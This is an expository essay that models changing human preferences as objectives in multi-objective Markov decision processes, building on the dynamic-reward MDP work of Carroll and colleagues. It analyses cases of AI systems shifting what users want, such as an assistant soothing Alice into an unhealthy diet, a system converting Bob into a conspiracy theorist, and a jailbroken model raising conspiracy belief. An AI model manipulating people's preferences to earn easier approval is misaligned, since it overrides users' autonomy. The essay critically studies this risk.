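# A person's past, present and future selves as objectives in multi-objective Markov decision processes

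## Decision processes with several objectives and with changing preferences

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to people's preferences. Most alignment methods represent those preferences as one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do, and then train the system to maximize its reward. A fixed function describes a person's preferences less well than it describes the score of a game, because people change their minds, and an assistant or recommender system that someone uses every day can cause those changes.

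One formal response to changing preferences divides the person into selves. Each self is the person in one state of mind and has its own reward function. The system has to serve several selves, much as a dam operator has to serve both farmers and a power company. Decision theorists already model the operator's problem as a multi-objective Markov decision process, and the hope is that the same tools will work for selves. "Self" is shorthand here and implies no view about personal identity.

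Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with a user called Alice. To protect her health, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can obey the earlier Alice or the present one, and it is unclear which has authority. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of unstable human feedback, ends with the same question about moral judgments, whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference or the later one.

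An assistant that takes a side between Alice's present and future selves, as it might between two people, can also determine the preferences by which she will later judge it. Suppose the developers trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

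### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. At step $t$, an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent then receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the next step begins.

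A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it looks only at the current state; more generally it can also take account of the step number or of what has happened before, and it can choose at random with fixed probabilities. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps. The return is the total reward over those steps, and since chance may play a part, one compares policies by their expected return:

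$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

When the process has no last step, the sum of rewards could grow without limit, so modellers usually multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The numerical example below has a finite horizon and no discounting.

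The MDP is convenient because its return is a single number. From a given starting point, any policy does better than another, worse, or equally well, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that every MDP with an infinite horizon and additive returns has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. With a finite horizon, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain.

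### Several objectives

A multi-objective MDP (MOMDP) has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary MDP, but its reward is a vector with one entry per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants to produce energy, meet the demand for irrigation and avoid floods. Each step gives a separate reward for each objective. A policy's return vector lists the expected total reward for each objective.

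Return vectors, unlike single numbers, cannot always be ranked. If one policy earns (5, 2) and another earns (3, 4), the first does better on one objective and worse on the other, so the vectors alone do not determine which policy is better. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its return vector is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one, so a policy that earns (5, 2) dominates one that earns (3, 1). Choosing a single best policy requires a scalarization, a rule such as a weighted sum that turns each return vector into one number to maximize.

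Some researchers hold that it is always enough to combine the objectives into a single number at the start and use an ordinary MDP. The best-known version of this view is Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which states that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of one scalar signal. Roijers and colleagues answer that the conversion takes two steps, and that either can fail. Someone has to supply the scalarization and then build an ordinary MDP whose additive returns reproduce it. In their example, a transport planner must decide whether a new train line is worth a spoiled view. The planner may be unable to price the view in advance but still be able to choose between finished plans.

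A single reward also hides the trade-offs behind a decision. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a household robot ran into a vase. With a single reward, the only explanation available is that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451, which tells the owner very little. With separate objectives, the explanation could be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute that estimate or decide that the dog would have been fine. If each objective stood for one of a person's selves, the vector of returns would likewise show which selves gain from a policy and which lose.

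### A reward function that can change

The objectives in a reservoir problem stay put. To describe a person whose standards move, Carroll and colleagues define the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$;
- a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

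A cognitive state $\theta$ is whatever determines how a person currently evaluates actions, which may include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition function describes how both the world and the person change, so the system's actions can change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues restrict $\Theta$ to reachable cognitive states, those that at least one policy could bring about with nonzero probability.

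Each member of the family $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that would take place while the person is in a different cognitive state. People do have preferences about such steps. For example, someone who is not being manipulated can object to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it, and their $R_\theta$ can represent that objection.

Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person as they are now. Applying it to the same person 80 years apart would almost certainly give different results. This deliberately modest definition captures biases and passing appetites along with considered values, and it leaves open whether hunger or a corrected false belief counts as a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward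 function beneath these biases and appetites that researchers could look for instead. Even if it exists, they see no practical way to find it, because researchers would have to correct perfectly for every bias in what people say or put people into an ideal frame of mind that nobody ever occupies.

They assume in their analysis that the reward functions and their dynamics are known. This is unrealistic, but it strengthens their argument, because any difficulty that remains under this assumption cannot be due to missing data.

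*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) extends the same basic model. It makes the person's beliefs a variable separate from $\theta$ and adds another for the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information and frames options. Designers and institutions control the interaction structure, while the learned policy controls the actions, so separating the two helps to trace a change in the person to one or the other. The extra variables do not determine whose evaluation to follow. Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as underdetermined without further assumptions about which of the evolving preferences should count.

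### The two Bobs

In Carroll and colleagues' smallest example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The premise is plausible. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,724 Americans in which a jailbroken GPT-4o was as effective at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it.

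The outside world has a single state, which one can ignore. Bob has two cognitive states, $\theta_{\text{natural}}$ and $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$; call him original Bob in the one and converted Bob in the other. He starts as original Bob. At each step the system either does nothing or influences him by showing him conspiracy content. Influence makes him converted Bob at the next step, whoever he was before. Doing nothing makes him original Bob at the next step, so the conversion wears off as soon as the system stops. Nothing is left to chance. The two reward functions are:

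| | The system does nothing | The system influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies no matter which Bob exists at the time. Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he became a believer, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

Suppose the system influences Bob in $n$ of $H$ steps, and each Bob adds up his own rewards over all the steps. Original Bob's total is $10(H-n) - 100n$, or $10H - 110n$, which is highest when $n = 0$ and lowest when $n = H$. The reverse is true for converted Bob, whose total is $100n - 100(H-n)$, or $200n - 100H$. With three steps, a policy of constant inaction is worth 30 to original Bob and −300 to converted Bob, and a policy of constant influence is worth −300 to original Bob and 300 to converted Bob.

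Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every reachable $\theta$. Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. An ordinary MDP never is, because it amounts to a DR-MDP with only one $\theta$. A change in $\theta$ alone does not create ambiguity either. In another of their examples, one self gives a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the other gives 25 and 20. The selves rate life in general differently, but both prefer inaction at every step, so always choosing inaction is optimal for both.

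The result for Bob depends on how each Bob ranks the two actions, not on the size of his numbers relative to the other Bob's. Multiplying everything in converted Bob's row by a thousand, for example, doesn't change his favourite policy. The relative sizes matter only when someone adds one self's rewards to another's, as any weighting of the selves must.

Most readers will side with original Bob and feel that converted Bob's opinion is worthless because the system manufactured it, but nothing in the model supports that feeling. Carroll and colleagues show this with a different story that has the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energized Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and would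 want the nudge even when she is tired. Yet here many people would call energized Diana her better self and favour the nudge, or at least hesitate. If the right answers for Bob and Diana do differ, no general rule that uses only the mathematical structure can give both. The model could be extended to include whatever relevant difference it leaves out, but somebody would have to decide what is relevant and express it in numbers, which is a large part of the original problem.

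### Why a larger state does not help

An ordinary MDP can represent changing preferences by including $\theta$ in the state and letting a single reward function depend on it.

The move is valid, and Carroll and colleagues prove a stronger result. For any rule that assigns a score to a complete course of events, they construct an ordinary MDP whose state is the entire history so far and whose only reward is the score, given at the last step. This MDP has exactly the same optimal policies as the DR-MDP under that rule. But the construction takes the rule as an input, so someone still has to choose which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step.

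The shortcut suggests a default in which whoever exists at a given step judges that step, and it looks like an answer only for that reason. Carroll and colleagues call this default real-time reward. It is one of several substantive choices, and it can favour a system that makes people easier to please. The DR-MDP keeps $\theta$ separate from the rest of the state so that the choice remains visible.

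### Influence and the inaction policy

Any claim that a system influenced someone depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the available actions is to do nothing, and the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always takes that action. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states $(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ that the inaction policy produces. A policy influences the person's reward if it produces any other distribution.

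Bob's natural reward evolution is simple: he remains original Bob throughout, with certainty. A policy that shows him conspiracy content at the first of three steps departs from this and so counts as influence. (As written, the sequence stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, so a conversion that results from the very last action falls outside it.)

Preferences can change naturally, so a system can influence a person by keeping their preferences fixed. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought that he would have come to question in time. If the chatbot keeps encouraging these patterns and he never questions them, it has influenced him even though his preferences have not changed. If Charlie instead changes his mind exactly as he would have without the chatbot, it has not influenced him, however large the change.

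The definition also does not require intent. A system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible still influences people by this definition if its behaviour happens to change what they want. Earlier work tended to treat such cases as side effects and to speak of incentives only when a system gains by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include both kinds of case, because accidental influence can also do harm. Influence is not bad by definition, since a tutoring system might teach poorly if it left its students' outlook exactly as it would have been without the system.

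The weak point is the baseline of doing nothing, which is well defined for Bob but hard to define for a social media feed, because the feed has to show something. Researchers who measure how far recommendation algorithms amplify content have compared them with a reverse-chronological feed, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and a policy may count as influence relative to one of these baselines but not another. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They defend the inaction policy as a tool for theoretical analysis, and add that designers have more reason to be cautious about influence when nobody can define inaction.

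### Two selves, two objectives?

Bob's problem looks like a reservoir problem in form. Each has two standards of success, and no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues note that choosing one scoring rule for a DR-MDP resembles scalarization in a MOMDP, and that both require a value judgement.

They also describe two differences between DR-MDPs and MOMDPs. The reservoir's operator cares about floods whatever the dam does. In a DR-MDP, however, the system's actions help determine which selves come to exist, so the objectives that should be used to judge a course of events may depend on that course. A MOMDP also doesn't record which reward function the person held at each step, because that information would be meaningless in its usual applications.

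The multi-objective literature does allow for people who change their minds. Hayes and colleagues consider a user who comes to care more about one objective and less about another. A system that has prepared several policies in advance can switch to the one that fits the new priorities. They note that the MOMDP is stationary here and only the external preferences have changed. Bob's change, however, is internal to the process, because one of the system's two actions causes it.

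It is easy to write the two Bobs' rewards as a vector with one objective for each Bob. With original Bob's entry first, inaction earns (10, −100) at each step and influence earns (−100, 100). It is much less clear what converted Bob's −100 means if the system leaves Bob alone and converted Bob never exists.

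## How selves are turned into objectives

The modeller can keep Converted Bob's −100 in the vector as the opinion of someone who could have existed, or drop it because he doesn't exist. These choices define different MOMDPs. In Hayes and colleagues' definition, the reward vector has a fixed length and depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The modeller therefore has to choose the objectives before the process starts, and include in the state anything else that a reward depends on.

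When selves are the objectives, the modeller must decide what each entry in the vector stands for and which steps it scores. If an entry stands for a cognitive state, that self can score either all the steps (the all-steps vector) or only the steps at which the person is in that state (the own-steps vector). An entry can also stand for a point in time, with its scores coming from whichever self the person turns out to be at that point (the dated vector).

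A ten-step version of an example from Carroll and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice. It is the case of two selves who both prefer inaction. As with Bob, influence produces the changed self at the next step, inaction produces the original self, and the person starts as the original self. The rewards are:

| | The system does nothing | The system influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
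| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

The inaction policy does nothing at each of the ten steps. A second policy, called the influence policy below, influences the person at the first nine steps and does nothing at the tenth.

### Every self judges every step

The all-steps vector has one entry for each cognitive state $\theta_i$ in $\Theta$. At every step, entry $i$ receives

$$r_i(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R_{\theta_i}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

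The person's actual state $\theta_t$ appears on the left-hand side but not on the right-hand side, because each self scores the step regardless of which self exists at the time. Under the inaction policy, the original self's total is $10 \times 5 = 50$ and the changed self's is $10 \times 25 = 250$. Under the influence policy, the original self's total is $9 \times 0 + 5 = 5$ and the changed self's is $9 \times 20 + 25 = 205$. Inaction therefore dominates influence, since both selves' totals are higher under inaction.

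Normative ambiguity is a property of this vector. The example is unambiguous because inaction maximizes both entries, so there is no trade-off and only one return vector is Pareto-optimal.

Each entry in the vector is named for a cognitive state and has no date. A past self is a state the person has left, the present self is the one they are in now, and a future self is one they have yet to enter. If the person goes back and forth between states, as Bob can, the same entry is both a past and a future self. The vector doesn't change as the person moves between states, so today's actions are scored by the preferences of past and future selves as well as the present one. This suits preferences about times when the person may no longer hold them. When Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, she expressed a preference about steps at which she would want something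 else, and the all-steps vector counts that preference at full strength.

The vector doesn't show which self existed at each step. If the system influences the person at $n$ of the ten steps, the original self's total is $50 - 5n$ and the changed self's is $250 - 5n$, no matter which steps those are. A policy that influences the person only at the first step earns (45, 245), and so does one that does so only at the last. Influence at the first step means the person spends the second step as the changed self, while with influence only at the last step, the changed self never appears within the ten steps. As long as the outside world doesn't react to the person's state of mind, deleting $\theta$ from the process would leave the available return vectors unchanged.

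The all-steps vector can also become very long. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much a player likes delivering onions rather than plates. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0. A player who starts at 0 can reach 1,024 different values within ten deliveries, so the vector would need 1,024 entries to cover a short game.

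### Each self judges only its own steps

The own-steps vector has the same list of entries, but a self scores a step only if the person is in that state when the step begins:

$$r_i(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} R_{\theta_i}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{if } \theta_t = \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under the inaction policy, the original self scores all ten steps and the changed self scores none, so the vector is (50, 0). Under the influence policy, the original self exists only at the first step, which it scores 0. The changed self scores each of the next eight steps 20 and the last step 25, so the vector is (0, 185). Neither policy dominates the other. The choice was obvious under the all-steps vector but is now a trade-off, even though both selves still prefer inaction.

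Here a past self keeps the reward it has accumulated, but it gains no more and has no influence unless the person returns to that state. A future self has no influence until the person reaches it. Alice's earlier instruction therefore counts for nothing when she asks for fast food, because the self who gave it is no longer the one evaluating what happens. Part of this has a precedent in philosophy. Carroll and colleagues cite Krister Bykvist's view that someone making such a choice should consider the people they could become and how those people would evaluate the worlds they are in.

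At any step exactly one self is present, so adding up the entries of the own-steps vector gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

which is real-time reward. Inaction scores 50 and influence scores 185. To see that 185 is the highest possible score, consider what one act of influence does. It costs 5 points at the current step, whoever is present, and it makes the next step worth 20 points more, because the changed self's numbers are 20 higher for either action. The net gain is 15 points at each of the first nine steps. At the tenth there is no next step to benefit, so the best action is to do nothing. The total is $50 + 9 \times 15 = 185$.

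Real-time reward therefore ranks the influence policy first, even though that policy does worse than inaction in both entries of the all-steps vector. So real-time reward is not an increasing function of that vector, and no positive weights on the two entries could reproduce it. It is not a function of that vector at all, because the two policies that earn (45, 245) have different real-time rewards, 65 for influencing only at the first step and 45 for influencing only at the last.

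Carroll and colleagues object to real-time reward because it can require a system to act against the wishes of every self. They would rather respect the person's autonomy where the selves agree. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, take the opposite view of a similar case. They study a planner who makes decisions for a group whose tastes change in response. The state of their MDP is the current profile of everyone's utility functions, and each profile is used to score only the actions taken while it holds. If the group has a single member, the planner maximizes real-time reward, apart from discounting. Kulkarni and Neth point out that the best long-run policy may choose an option that every current member likes less than some alternative, if the choice leads to high rewards later. Earlier work had treated a ban on such choices as a sound principle, but Kulkarni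 and Neth reject it for long-run welfare.

Their reasoning is persuasive when everyone accepts something worse now for something better later. It fits the two-selves example badly, because here the later self also prefers inaction at every step. The influence policy scores higher only because it produces a self who gives higher numbers to everything. Subtracting 20 from both of the changed self's rewards leaves its preferences between policies unchanged, because every policy's all-steps entry for that self falls by 200 points. But the subtraction lowers the influence policy's real-time reward from 185 to 5, while inaction still scores 50.

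One could reply that the 20 points measure real happiness, which both selves undervalue. That would be a reason to care about the level of the numbers, but data on preferences seldom reveal it. The usual statistical model of how people choose between options depends only on differences between rewards, so an added constant can't be detected from the data. Kulkarni and Neth's axioms don't determine the level either. They require the planner to rank options within each profile by total utility, but none of them compares options across profiles. A bonus for being in a particular profile would therefore satisfy them all and could still change which policy is best in the long run.

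### What putting θ in the state settles

The own-steps vector needs $\theta$ in the state, since the reward depends on it, but a larger state still does not choose the judge.

The reward for a step has the general form $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the person's cognitive states before and after the action. The person may evaluate the step differently in each state. Carroll and colleagues point out that treating real-time reward as the default means ignoring $\theta_{t+1}$ for no stated reason.

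The choice between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ can reverse the answer for Bob. Suppose he is original Bob and one step remains. If the Bob who exists before the action judges it, inaction scores 10 and influence scores −100, so the system should leave him alone. If the Bob who exists afterwards judges it, original Bob gives inaction 10 but converted Bob gives influence 100, so the system should convert him. Both rules are valid reward functions for the same MDP and state.

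### One objective per point in time

The words "past", "present" and "future" most naturally refer to dates, and the dated vector takes them that way. It has one entry for each step $k$, and the judge for that entry is the self who exists at step $k$. That self scores the whole course of events $\xi$:

$$U_k(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

At step $t$, entries with $k < t$ belong to past selves, entry $t$ to the present self, and entries with $k > t$ to future selves. The judges for the past entries are known, but the judges for the future entries depend partly on what the system does next.

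The scores form a square grid with a row for each judge and a column for each step. The cell in row $k$ and column $t$ holds the score that the self of step $k$ gives to step $t$. The entries of the dated vector are the row totals, and real-time reward is the sum along the diagonal. For the influence policy, the first row has nine zeros followed by a 5, and each of the other nine rows has nine 20s followed by a 25. The diagonal sum is $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25$, again 185.

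The grid also helps to place existing training methods. As Kanwal and Tran interpret the DR-MDP, methods that infer a reward function from a person's demonstrations favour early preferences, so they rely on a row near the top of the grid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs, favours later or retrospective preferences, so it relies on a row near the bottom. Recommender systems favour immediate engagement, which lies on the diagonal.

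The row totals for the two policies can now go beside the earlier figures:

| | Inaction policy | Influence policy |
|---|---|---|
| All-steps vector (original self, changed self) | (50, 250) | (5, 205) |
| Own-steps vector (original self, changed self) | (50, 0) | (0, 185) |
| Dated vector, entry for the first step | 50 | 5 |
| Dated vector, each of the other nine entries | 50 | 205 |
| Real-time reward | 50 | 185 |

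In nine of its ten entries, the dated vector rises from 50 to 205 when the system switches from inaction to influence, even though both selves prefer inaction. The 50 is the original self's score for inaction, and the 205 is the changed self's score for influence. The changed self would have given inaction 250. Influence fails to dominate inaction only because of the entry for the first step, which the original self scores under every policy. If a modeller left that entry out, influence would Pareto-dominate inaction.

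Chance makes the entries even harder to interpret. Suppose the system tries to influence the person at the first step, succeeds half the time, and then does nothing. If the attempt succeeds, the self at the second step is the changed one, whose total is 245, and if it fails, that self is the original one, whose total is 45. The expected value of the second entry is 145, a score that neither self would give to any possible course of events, since the original self's totals never exceed 50 and the changed self's never fall below 200.

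### The memory that dated objectives need

A MOMDP assigns rewards at each step, but the dated vector cannot be computed this way if the state contains only $s$ and $\theta$. At the third step, the self whose judgment gives the eighth entry is not yet known. By the time that self arrives, the details of the third step are no longer in the state. The scores given by past selves raise the opposite problem, because the state must keep a record of who those selves were.

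Planning researchers have long dealt with rewards of this kind. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines a decision process that is identical to an MDP except that the reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes the standard solution, which is to translate the process into an MDP whose states include just enough extra information about the past to make the reward depend on the current state alone.

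Carroll and colleagues' reduction theorem turns a DR-MDP with a chosen scoring rule into an ordinary MDP by keeping the whole history in the state. Every course of events then has the same score in both models, so the same policies are best in both. The same argument works for several scoring rules at once. If the last reward is the vector $(U_0, \dots, U_{H-1})$, the result is a MOMDP whose return vector is the dated vector.

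Keeping the full history in the state makes the number of states grow quickly. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences of actions, even when nothing is left to chance. Some rules need much less. Real-time reward needs only the current $\theta$, as Carroll and colleagues note, though they leave open which other rules can do without the history. The dated vector needs more than the current $\theta$ but less than the full history. The state only has to hold a running total, for each self, of what that self would have awarded so far, and a record of which self existed at each past step. At the end, each entry in the vector is the running total of the self who existed at that step. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) also avoids storing the full history, for rewards written in a formal logic. It adds to the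 state a set of small automata that track only the features of the past that matter to the reward, and proves that the extended MDP is equivalent to the original process.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies much the same idea to groups, treating each person at each checkpoint as a separate individual. In its example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how many times each friend has been to their preferred type of restaurant so far. The overall score is the product of all these counts, so after thirty dinners it is a product of fifteen numbers. Multiplying the counts rewards balance, since a single zero makes the whole score zero. The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. If the friends all prefer different types of restaurant and the first checkpoint comes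 after one dinner, at least four counts are zero, so the score is zero whatever the assistant books. To score well, the assistant has to remember where the group has already eaten.

The friends in this example keep the same tastes throughout, and only their record of satisfaction changes. A given friend's count therefore measures the same thing at every checkpoint, which makes the dated entries easier to compare than those of a person whose standards change. Klassen and colleagues also observe that DR-MDPs resemble reward machines, which are automata that change state in response to events and can give different rewards in each state. One such machine gives a reward of 1 only if dessert comes after the main course. The resemblance is closest under real-time reward, where $\theta$ acts as the machine's state and selects the reward function in force. In a DR-MDP, however, the other reward functions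 still score the step, and a modeller may decide to count those scores.

### How far the likeness to a MOMDP goes

The two differences that Carroll and colleagues draw between DR-MDPs and MOMDPs make it harder to interpret a MOMDP's return vector in the usual way. They don't prevent us from formulating the MOMDP, because any of these vectors gives a formally correct one if the state is large enough.

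One difference is that the objectives that should be used to evaluate a course of events may depend on that course. The dated vector builds this dependence in, but its entries have no fixed standard, so an entry may be higher only because a different self is judging. In the own-steps vector, each entry keeps its standard but covers a varying number of steps. Under the influence policy, the changed self exists for nine steps and its entry is 185, or about 20.6 per step. If the system instead influences the person once and then does nothing, the changed self exists for only one step, which it rates 25. Its entry is then far lower, even though that self is better served while it exists.

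The other difference is that a MOMDP does not record which reward function the person held at each step. Any rule that gives the present self special standing depends on this record. The own-steps and dated vectors recover it by putting it in the state. The all-steps vector leaves it out, so that vector could not distinguish the policy that influences at the first step from the one that influences at the last.

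In the all-steps vector, unlike in the other two, a given entry always records the same self's evaluation of the same steps, whichever policy is followed. Pareto dominance therefore keeps its ordinary meaning. The vector also includes selves who never exist under either of the policies being compared, and an objection from one such self is enough to prevent dominance. For example, converted Bob's −100 counts in full even if the system never converts him.

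## Weighting the selves in a single score

Neither constant inaction nor constant influence dominates the other for Bob, so a system that has to act anyway needs a scalarization. The simplest is linear scalarization, which gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted entries of the return vector. In Hayes and colleagues' definition the weights are positive and sum to 1:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

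Take the all-steps vector over ten steps, with original Bob's total first. Constant inaction earns (100, −1000) and constant influence earns (−1000, 1000). If original Bob has weight $w$ and converted Bob has $1-w$, the two scores are:

- inaction: $100w - 1000(1-w) = 1100w - 1000$
- influence: $-1000w + 1000(1-w) = 1000 - 2000w$

They are equal at $w = 20/31$, or about 0.65. Above that weight the system leaves Bob alone, and below it the system converts him. With equal weights, the system therefore converts him, for a score of 0 compared with −450 for inaction. Equal weights favor conversion because converted Bob gains 200 points from each step of influence, while original Bob loses only 110.

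The same figures rule out any compromise. A step of influence changes the score by $200(1-w) - 110w$, however many such steps came before, so if one is worthwhile then all ten are. Lowering original Bob's weight from 0.99 to 0.65 changes nothing in the system's behaviour, and lowering it from 0.65 to 0.64 reverses that behaviour completely. Hayes and colleagues give a milder version of this warning to engineers, who can't expect to double a plant's power output by doubling its weight. (Both Bobs here count all ten steps equally. If they discounted the future at different rates, the balance between them would shift from step to step.)

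### The exchange rate between selves

A weighted sum is easiest to justify when the objectives have prices. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods traded on an open market, where the weight on each good is its unit price. One Bob's points have no price in terms of the other's. Multiplying converted Bob's rewards by ten does not change his ranking of policies, but original Bob then needs a weight above $2000/2110$, or about 0.95, to be left alone.

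Better data would not settle the scale of the rewards, because the usual statistical model of choice estimates the size of a reward difference from how consistently someone picks the better option. A convert who never wavers would therefore appear to have very intense preferences, even if he is merely decisive.

An obvious repair is to rescale each self's total so that 0 is the worst it could get and 1 is the best. With $n$ steps of influence out of ten, original Bob then scores $1 - n/10$ and converted Bob scores $n/10$. These scores always add up to 1, so every policy gets the same score under equal weights, and if the weights differ at all, the Bob with the larger weight gets his way on all ten steps. Rescaling removes an arbitrary feature of the numbers, but in Bob's case that feature alone had determined the best policy, which now depends on the choice of weights instead.

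### Rules that compromise

Nonlinear rules can settle on a mixture. Three standard ones are easy to try on Bob:

- Maximin chooses the policy whose worst-off self has the highest total.
- The Nash product multiplies the selves' gains over some baseline and chooses the policy with the largest product. Here the baseline is each self's worst possible total, which is −1000 for both Bobs.
- Minimax regret compares each self's total with the best that self could have had, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible.

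Suppose for now that the system may randomize, so that the average number of influenced steps need not be whole. The rules then give these results, with expected totals rounded:

| Rule | Steps with influence | Original Bob's total | Converted Bob's total | Steps with influence if converted Bob's rewards are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 35% | −290 | −290 | 48% |
| Nash product | 50% | −450 | 0 | 50% |
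| Minimax regret | 65% | −610 | 290 | 95% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 100% | −1000 | 1000 | 100% |

Under maximin, the system influences Bob on $11/31$ of the steps, which makes the two Bobs' totals equal. Each gets about −29 per step, although original Bob could have had 10 and converted Bob 100. Maximin protects the worst-off self, which is an attractive idea when everyone involved exists. Here it has the system influence Bob on about a third of the steps to compensate converted Bob for the fact that he would never exist if the system did nothing.

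Only the Nash product is unaffected by the change of scale, because multiplying one self's gains by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten. But it depends heavily on the baseline. If the modeller measures gains from constant inaction, any influence is a loss for original Bob, so no policy gives both selves a gain and the system does nothing. Another weakness of maximin is that adding a constant to one self's rewards can change which self counts as worst off. Regret and the Nash product with a worst-case baseline use only differences between the same self's scores, so added constants cancel out.

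### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

If the rule is nonlinear, it matters whether the system applies it before or after averaging over random outcomes. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Scalarized expected returns (SER) averages the return vectors, then applies the rule, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, where $\mathbf{G}$ is the return vector of a single run. Expected scalarized returns (ESR) applies the rule to each run, then averages the results, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$. The two criteria are identical when the rule is a weighted sum.

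Suppose the system tosses a biased coin once, at the start. With probability $20/31$ it leaves Bob alone for all ten steps, and with probability $11/31$ it influences him at all ten. Each Bob's expected total is about −290, and no policy scores higher on maximin under SER. But one of the Bobs gets −1000 whichever way the coin falls, so the coin policy scores −1000 under ESR. The best policy under ESR is to influence Bob at exactly four steps, which gives (−340, −200) and a worst-off total of −340.

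Hayes and colleagues ask whether the user benefits from the average over many runs or from a single outcome. A patient, for instance, cares about how their own treatment turns out, not the average over every time it could be tried. Bob also has only one life, which favours ESR. A company that averages over a million people like Bob would find the coin acceptable.

Nonlinear rules also require more memory. The system cannot choose a policy by applying maximin one step at a time, because at each step one of the Bobs gives −100 whatever the system does, so every policy would score −1000. To find the four-step policy, it has to keep count of what it has already done. A weighted sum doesn't require this record because it turns the reward vector at each step into a single reward, which the system can add up as in an ordinary MDP.

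### Weights that depend on what happens

So far each Bob has had one weight for the whole run. The weights can also vary from step to step, and they can depend on the course of events $\xi$:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} w_t(\theta, \xi)\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for DR-MDPs, and six of them fit this pattern. (The remaining two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, also restrict which policies are allowed.) They differ in which self gets the weight:

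| Objective | Whose reward function scores step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self who exists at step $t$ |
| Final reward | The self who exists after the last step |
| Initial reward | The self who exists at the start |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves who could exist at step $t$ under the inaction policy, weighted by their probabilities |
| Myopic reward | The present self, who scores the current step only; later steps get no weight |
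| Privileged reward | One self, $\theta^*$, whom the designer picks in advance |

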